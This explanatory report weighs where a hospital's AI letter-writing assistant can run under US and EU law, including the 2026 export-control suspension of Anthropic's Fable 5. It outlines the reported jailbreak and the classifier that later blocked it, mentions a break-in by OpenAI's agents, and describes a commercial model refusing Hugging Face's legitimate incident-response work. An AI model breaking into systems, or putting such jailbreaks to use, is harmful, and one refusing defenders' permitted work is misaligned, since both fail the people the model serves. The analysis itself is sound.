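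AWS says that since it began publishing the figure in 2020, it has not given the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. It also encourages customers to encrypt their data, because it can't hand over readable data it doesn't have. Outsiders can't fully check such figures, because US law lets companies publish the number of national security orders only in broad ranges. Still, nobody has publicly produced a counterexample to AWS's claim.

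These premises support the conclusion that a US-owned provider can't guarantee immunity from US orders, at least while it can read the data. They don't show that such orders are common or that a hospital is a likely target. A hospital that treats foreign politicians or soldiers has more reason to worry than one that mostly treats local residents.

### Washington's defence of the Act

In November 2026 the US government began a campaign against these objections. Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law* describes a cable dated 23 November, seen by Reuters, in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments before 19 December. They were to explain that the Justice Department oversees requests under the Act, that judges can review them and that other legal protections apply. Rubio contrasted this with Chinese law, which he said gives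 companies no effective right of appeal.

Judicial review is a safeguard against arbitrary seizure, and the comparison with China is fair on that point. But judicial review doesn't resolve the complaint about sovereignty, because the judge would be American and would apply US law. It is also a much stronger safeguard for criminal warrants than for surveillance under Section 702, where no judge approves the individual target.

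### Four places to run the assistant

The hospital could move to a European-run service that uses US technology, such as S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software in France and is controlled by the French defence company Thales. In December 2025 S3NS obtained SecNumCloud, a demanding French security qualification. It requires a provider to have its headquarters in the EU and limits non-EU shareholders to 24% of the company each and 39% together. A US court could still give orders to Google, but S3NS is designed to give Google no access to customers' data.

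| Where the assistant runs | Compelled disclosure | Staff access | Dependence on foreign updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US provider's European region | German courts can order the subsidiary, US courts the parent | The provider's staff, possibly from outside Europe | High; the US company writes and installs updates |
| S3NS | French courts can order S3NS; a US order to Google should find no data to hand over | S3NS staff in Europe | High; Google writes the software, and S3NS checks updates before installing them |
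| European provider | Courts in its home country, and possibly elsewhere if it does business abroad | The provider's own staff | Lower for its own cloud software, but it still uses foreign chips and firmware |
| The hospital's own machines | German courts can order the hospital directly | Hospital staff and contractors | Some; chips, firmware and other software still come from abroad |

A hospital that runs its own machines can be most certain of knowing about an order, because the order has to come to the hospital. But it also has to defend those machines. A hospital without a security team could easily trade a small risk of a US order for a larger risk of theft by criminals. A European provider seems a better choice for such a hospital, if the service is good enough and the provider has few ties to the United States.

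### What governments already buy and block

In October 2025, the European Commission published sovereignty criteria for its own cloud purchases. They score a service on eight subjects, including its ownership, legal exposure, supply chain and environmental impact. Legal exposure counts for 10% of the score and the supply chain for 20%. A buyer can set a minimum level for each subject, so a provider can't make up for a serious legal weakness with a good score elsewhere. In April 2026, the Commission awarded contracts to supply EU institutions with sovereign cloud services, worth up to €180 million over six years, according to Biometric Update.

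The Dutch government has prohibited the US company Kyndryl from buying the Dutch cloud provider Solvinity for about €100 million, citing national security. Solvinity supports DigiD, the login that Dutch residents use for health care, tax and other public services. The government confirmed its decision on 13 October 2026 after a review, though proceedings continue.

The decision was about ownership, since the servers, staff and data could have stayed in the Netherlands. There is no public evidence that US authorities had sought DigiD data or that either company had mishandled any. DigiD doesn't store medical records, but it controls access to services that do. The Dutch government evidently thought the possible harm serious enough to act without waiting for an incident.

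### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a common European system of this kind in the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA). Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes it as an attempt to scale up ideas that France had tested in SecNumCloud. The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both approve it. The latest step reported in Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) is a draft report that two members of the Parliament presented on 11 November, which isn't the Parliament's final position. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* gives late 2027 as the target for adoption.

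The proposal has four levels of assurance, which Mondaq summarises as follows:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Storage and processing on infrastructure in the EU |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from other countries, and openness about the software supply chain |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with citizenship rules for staff; the Commission can admit providers from approved countries |
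| 4 | Full transparency and control over the software supply chain, with no foreign interference |

Providers would assess themselves for level 1, while independent auditors would check the higher levels. The Commission expects only 1% of public services to need level 4.

The effect on the hospital would depend on who owns it. If it is public, Germany would have to assess whether its work helps preserve public order. If it does, the hospital could buy cloud services only at the level the assessment required (2, 3 or 4), and would normally have at most 12 months to move. If not, it would need level 1, which a US provider's Frankfurt region could probably meet. In either case, the hospital could claim an exception if no suitable service existed or if the cost were disproportionate.

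A private hospital would have no such duty at first, though Article 31 would let it carry out its own assessment. The same article would let the Commission later require private organisations in critical sectors, including health care, to carry out assessments and take protective measures.

US providers could reach level 3 only if the Commission approved the United States under Article 18. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has said that the CLOUD Act makes the stricter requirements "difficult to reach". But a country whose courts can order disclosure may still qualify, because the test is whether its powers conflict with the Data Act's rule on foreign access, and that rule allows specific orders that a court can properly review. Washington's points about judicial review are therefore relevant. A criminal warrant might pass the test, but Section 702 would be less likely to.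 Article 18 also requires, among other things, that the country can't force a provider to interrupt its service.

The proposal has critics on both sides. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research group, accepts that Europe has good reason to reduce its dependence, but argues that the highest levels confuse sovereignty with isolation, which it thinks is unrealistic for the most important cloud and AI services. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report by Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026), argues instead that the law will probably preserve the status quo. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* adds that only 15 of 120 points in a tender would serve purely to favour European suppliers.

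The Parliament's draft report addresses weak enforcement. Its two sponsors fear "label shopping", in which providers seek approval wherever it is easiest to get. They want accredited auditors to apply common standards. This seems a sensible change, because under the Commission's text the country where a provider has its head office leads the assessment, though other countries can object.

### Why the cost estimates differ so much

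The think tank ECIPE estimates that the law would cost Europe €115 billion between 2027 and 2036. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, paid for the study. ITPro compares the study's figure with the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion.

Most of the difference comes from private companies. InfoCom's *Η Ευρώπη θέλει τεχνολογική απεξάρτηση, οι αμερικανικοί κολοσσοί προειδοποιούν* (2026), a Greek report, gives the study's two main assumptions: the Commission would use Article 31 to cover 25% of private cloud services in critical sectors, and 20% of affected computing work would need level 3 or 4. On those assumptions, private companies would bear about €80 billion of the cost. The proposal allows such an extension but doesn't require it, so this part of the estimate depends on a decision that nobody has made.

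Without the private costs, about €35 billion would remain, still nearly twice the Commission's figure. ECIPE counts the cost of moving applications and rewriting software much more fully. It estimates this cost at €79.1 billion for public and private users together, and adds €34 billion for higher cloud prices and €1.9 billion for delayed benefits. Software built around one company's databases and login system needs rewriting to run on another's.

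CCIA Europe accuses the Commission of overlooking €33.3 billion in public spending, the cost of rewriting software, and up to €80 billion in private costs. The public and private totals already include the rewriting cost, so adding all three would count it twice and give about €192 billion, far more than the study's central estimate.

The Commission's figures are also uncertain. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* reports a total between €820 million and €4.4 billion, and says the Commission finds the cost of moving existing systems "more difficult to estimate". That may explain part of the gap between this total and €18 billion. The Commission expects a medium-sized municipality that moves about 30% of its systems to spend €4.7 million to €6 million over five years.

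ECIPE's estimates range from €35.6 billion to €233 billion, depending on how widely the EU applies the strict rules. ECIPE didn't estimate the value of better security or independence, so its study can't show whether the law is worth its cost. Critics quoted in Cybernews' *US tech lobbies warn Europe* reply that dependence is also expensive, because Europeans already pay US cloud companies well over €11.5 billion a year. But most of that money buys services that a European provider would also charge for, so the comparison should include only the difference in price and risk.

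## Who can cut off access to a hosted model

A court order to hand over the hospital's letters doesn't interrupt the assistant, so the staff may never notice. But if a government orders the operator to stop serving the hospital, the clerks have no drafts the next morning. Encryption limits what the operator can disclose, but it doesn't keep the service running, because the operator can switch off a virtual machine or close an account without reading anything stored there.

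Encryption can add another way to lose the service. The assistant needs the master key in the hospital's basement, so it can't start if the key device breaks. But encryption also makes it safer to keep a spare copy of the weights and letters with a second company, which can't read them.

Who can stop the assistant depends on how the hospital runs it.

| Who or what stops it | Model bought as a service | Hospital's own copy on rented machines | Hospital's own copy on its own machines |
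|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Can withdraw or change the model | Can't reach the copy | Can't reach the copy |
| The cloud operator | Can stop the service if it hosts the model | Can stop the machines and lock the storage | Has no control |
| The US government | Can order a US developer or operator to stop | Can order a US operator to stop | Can restrict new chips, updates and support from US companies |
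| Fire, war or a power cut | Stops the service unless the provider has other sites | Stops it unless the hospital can start a copy elsewhere | Same, and the hospital has to do the repairs |

### Fable 5's first three days

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, and both were offline three days later. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend software.

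Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two accounts of Friday 12 June. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, citing a "national security threat" it did not explain. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to act.

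A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. that Friday, so customers had at most a few hours' warning. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

The letter's central demand, quoted in News Times (2026), was that Anthropic obtain a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located. It didn't order a shutdown. US export law also covers "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The licence requirement therefore applied to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, even one who worked for Anthropic.

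A hosted model receives requests from accounts, and an account doesn't reveal the nationality of the person using it. One hospital account may serve clerks from a dozen countries. National Law Review adds that foreign nationals can reach a model indirectly, through internal tools and automated agents that call it.

Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Even a good check would have left Anthropic in breach, and Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties. For example, if a service had 100 million users, 30 million of them foreign nationals, a check that wrongly admitted 1% of the foreign nationals would give 300,000 people access that the order prohibited.

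### The government's reasons

Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that one of the letter's two legal grounds was an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

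The fullest public explanation came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told a House committee the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such assessments, but the report of the hearing includes no CAISI findings. Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review, which he said the law didn't require.

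Distrust probably contributed. According to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Other outlets named the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic told another publication that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

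### Amazon's warning

The jailbreak report came from researchers at Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models on its cloud and has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. GeekWire reports that Amazon plans to invest up to $20 billion more.

Several established outlets reported that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy had raised the matter with the government. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Arab News, cites a person familiar with the matter who said Jassy was among several technology leaders who did so. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak during a call on another subject, and that White House officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about other companies' models.

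Amazon hasn't confirmed any of this, and Kessler declined to confirm or deny it, but the reports are consistent enough that the conversation very likely took place. It is less certain that the conversation caused the order, since Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 by prompting it, as a customer could, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Amazon used its access as a host. But Amazon had a stake in Anthropic, sold Anthropic's models and could reach senior officials within a day, while a hospital that used Fable 5 had no comparable way to object.

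### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it saw in a demonstration were minor and already known. The company argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

Anthropic later tested the claim that Fable 5 had revealed something special. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon report also contained one working demonstration of an attack, which all eight other models that Anthropic tested could reproduce. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the report's contents.

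This is good evidence that the reported jailbreak did little harm, although Anthropic ran the tests and chose the outside reader. It is weaker evidence that the government had nothing to fear, because Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. The company also expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official could reasonably have worried more about the next jailbreak than the reported one, but the same reason for worry existed on 9 June, when the government let the release go ahead.

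### Restoration and the unanswered legal question

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. The company said access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible.

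Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier with the government's help. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The finding about the old safeguards makes it harder to see why they required a shutdown.

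The order's legality is doubtful. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown points out that a bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Because Lutnick withdrew the controls, a court may never decide the matter, much as the Supreme Court never decided the case about emails Microsoft stored in Dublin.

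The power to issue such letters remains. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau can limit the spread of their models if they don't cooperate voluntarily. Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering warns investors that similar actions could follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### The prosecutor's email account

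Export controls restrict a product and can affect every customer of one model, whereas sanctions restrict dealings with a person or organisation, so one customer can lose many services at once. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. According to heise online's *Criminal Court*, the Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

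Microsoft disputes part of this. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine reports that Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while Khan's account was being disconnected. Both versions can be true if Khan lost his account but his colleagues kept theirs. It remains unclear who disconnected Khan's account and who made the decision.

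The court has since replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product. The switch now looks prudent because on 9 October 2026 the US government sanctioned the whole court, and the sanctions generally forbid US companies to provide it with services. According to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*, temporary licences still allow some dealings, and the broadest expires on 7 April 2027. Another licence covers email, web hosting and video calls. Peter Harrell, a sanctions scholar quoted in Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*, thinks Washington included it partly to avoid strengthening Europe's case for leaving US providers.

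No single US statute lets an official turn off Europe's cloud services. David Newman, a lawyer speaking alongside Microsoft, made this point in October 2026 when he said that US law contains no "standing kill switch", according to Cybernews' *Every law enforcement data request crosses his desk*. But export controls removed a model worldwide within hours, and individual judges have lost their bank cards and online accounts because of sanctions. An ordinary hospital is unlikely to be sanctioned, and could more easily lose a service because of an order aimed at the provider.

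### Damage to a data centre

A service can also stop without anyone ordering it. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. AWS said two sites in the Emirates took direct hits, and it advised customers in the region to move their work elsewhere.

Cloud operators build a region from several separate sites so that customers can keep working if one site fails. This works well against a fire or a power cut, but less well when a war damages two sites at once. Customers with a recent copy in another region could restart there. A hospital that had kept every copy in one country, perhaps for good legal reasons, would have found it much harder to recover.

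### A refusal during an emergency

A user can also lose a model's help while the service is running normally. Hugging Face's responders first turned to a commercial model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. They then used an open-weight model on their own machines to analyse the attack logs.

The refusal is understandable, because attack logs contain an intruder's commands and a filter can't easily distinguish a defender who submits them from a criminal. But the defenders needed help too urgently to argue with a provider. By running the model themselves, they also kept the logs, which can contain passwords, inside the company. The hospital could have a similar problem if a doctor asked a hosted model about a poisoning and the safeguards wrongly blocked the question as an attempt to cause one.

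### The case for hosting and the case against

A provider that hosts its model can watch for misuse, ban the accounts responsible and repair the safeguards for every user at once. After the Amazon report, Anthropic repaired its safeguards in under three weeks. It also requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, which helps it find jailbreaks. None of this is possible once a developer publishes the weights. The developer can release a safer version, but people who want the old one can keep it.

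The same control lets the provider, or a government that can give it orders, withdraw the model from everyone who depends on it. The 30-day rule also has a drawback, because the provider would keep patient data on its machines for a month. Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals don't care about export rules. In June, defenders, who obey those rules, lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers could.

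The safety gained from being able to shut off a hosted model depends on how much more capable it is than the models anyone can download. If it is far better at planning attacks, shutting it off denies criminals something they can't get elsewhere. If freely available models can do the same work, a shutdown mostly hurts honest users. The hospital's letter-writing model is already public, so keeping it under central control would add almost no safety.

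Even if some models need an off switch, not every procedure for using it is acceptable. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A private letter with a 90-minute ultimatum falls well short of that standard. The 26 June list of approved organisations shows that officials could exempt particular users. A better procedure would decide such exemptions, for hospitals for example, before a shutdown. In a real emergency, however, a long notice period would also give attackers time to use the model.

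### What self-hosting fixes and what it leaves

The hospital has its own copy of the model, so a government order to the developer, like the one in June, couldn't cut off its access to the assistant. If the hospital also owned the machines that run the model, it could keep using the assistant during a dispute with a cloud operator.

The hospital would still need two 80 GB GPUs to run the model, and if either failed, the assistant would stop until the hospital found a replacement. A US restriction on exporting chips to Germany, which seems unlikely today, would make the GPUs in the basement hard to replace, though it wouldn't disable them.

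The hospital could refuse foreign driver and firmware updates and keep an old system running for years, but known flaws like the one in NVIDIA's container software would remain unpatched. The model would also become outdated, and if developers stopped publishing weights, the hospital would fall further behind each year.

The hardest part of running a model in-house is hiring skilled staff. Someone has to notice a failed disk at night, install urgent fixes and decide whether an odd draft is a fault or an attack. A basement server that works 99% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year, compared with about nine for a well-run cloud service that works 99.9% of the time. A hospital with no security team would probably lose more hours by moving everything into the basement than it would from any government cutting off its access.

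Having a fallback as well as a main system is safer than relying on one system. If the two fail independently and each works 99% of the time, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year (0.01 × 0.01 × 8,760 hours). Their failures aren't independent if they share a power supply, a login service or a supplier, so the fallback should share as little as possible with the main system.

### A fallback for the hospital

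The hospital should first find out which of its programs depend on a hosted model. National Law Review advises checking model names, aliases and automatic fallback routes, since a product can call a suspended model without showing this on screen. The correspondence assistant is easy to check, but a dictation program from an outside supplier may send recordings to a model the hospital doesn't know about.

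The hospital then needs to know how much extra work an interruption would create. If the assistant writes 2,000 drafts a day and a clerk needs three extra minutes to write each letter without a draft, a day's interruption adds 100 hours of work, enough to occupy more than 12 full-time clerks for the day. The hospital can't find 12 clerks overnight, so it should decide in advance which letters can wait.

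A second model from the same provider is the easiest fallback to arrange, and it would have worked in June because Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. It wouldn't help if an order covered the whole company, and it may not do the job as well. A ServeTheHome writer's programming project stopped because Opus was "much less accurate" at it than Fable 5.

A better fallback for the hospital is a compressed copy of its own model. At 4 bits per weight, the file shrinks to 35 GB and fits on a single GPU in the basement. Staff should test this less accurate copy on old emails before they need it. If it makes no serious errors in 200 test drafts, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. With 2,000 drafts a day, that would be 30 serious errors a day, so clerks would have to keep checking every draft.

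While it still has access, the hospital has to copy the weights, the system prompt, the filters, the exact versions of its software and a recent set of the letters. It must encrypt all of this and keep a spare master key somewhere other than the basement. If it makes a copy every midnight and loses access at 5 p.m., it loses 17 hours of new records.

Contracts can make a planned move to another provider easier. The EU Data Act gives cloud customers a right to switch providers with at most two months' notice, normally followed by a transition of up to 30 days. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. The hospital should also get a written right to download its fine-tuned weights in a standard format, because some managed platforms let customers train a model but not export it. However, no contract can oblige a US company to ignore a US order, and a three-month exit process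 does not help if the service is cut off within hours.

Twice a year, the hospital could practice for a cutoff by blocking its own connection to the cloud operator for a day and measuring how long the clerks wait for their first draft. If the clerks normally log in through the operator's service, they may also be locked out of the server in the basement.
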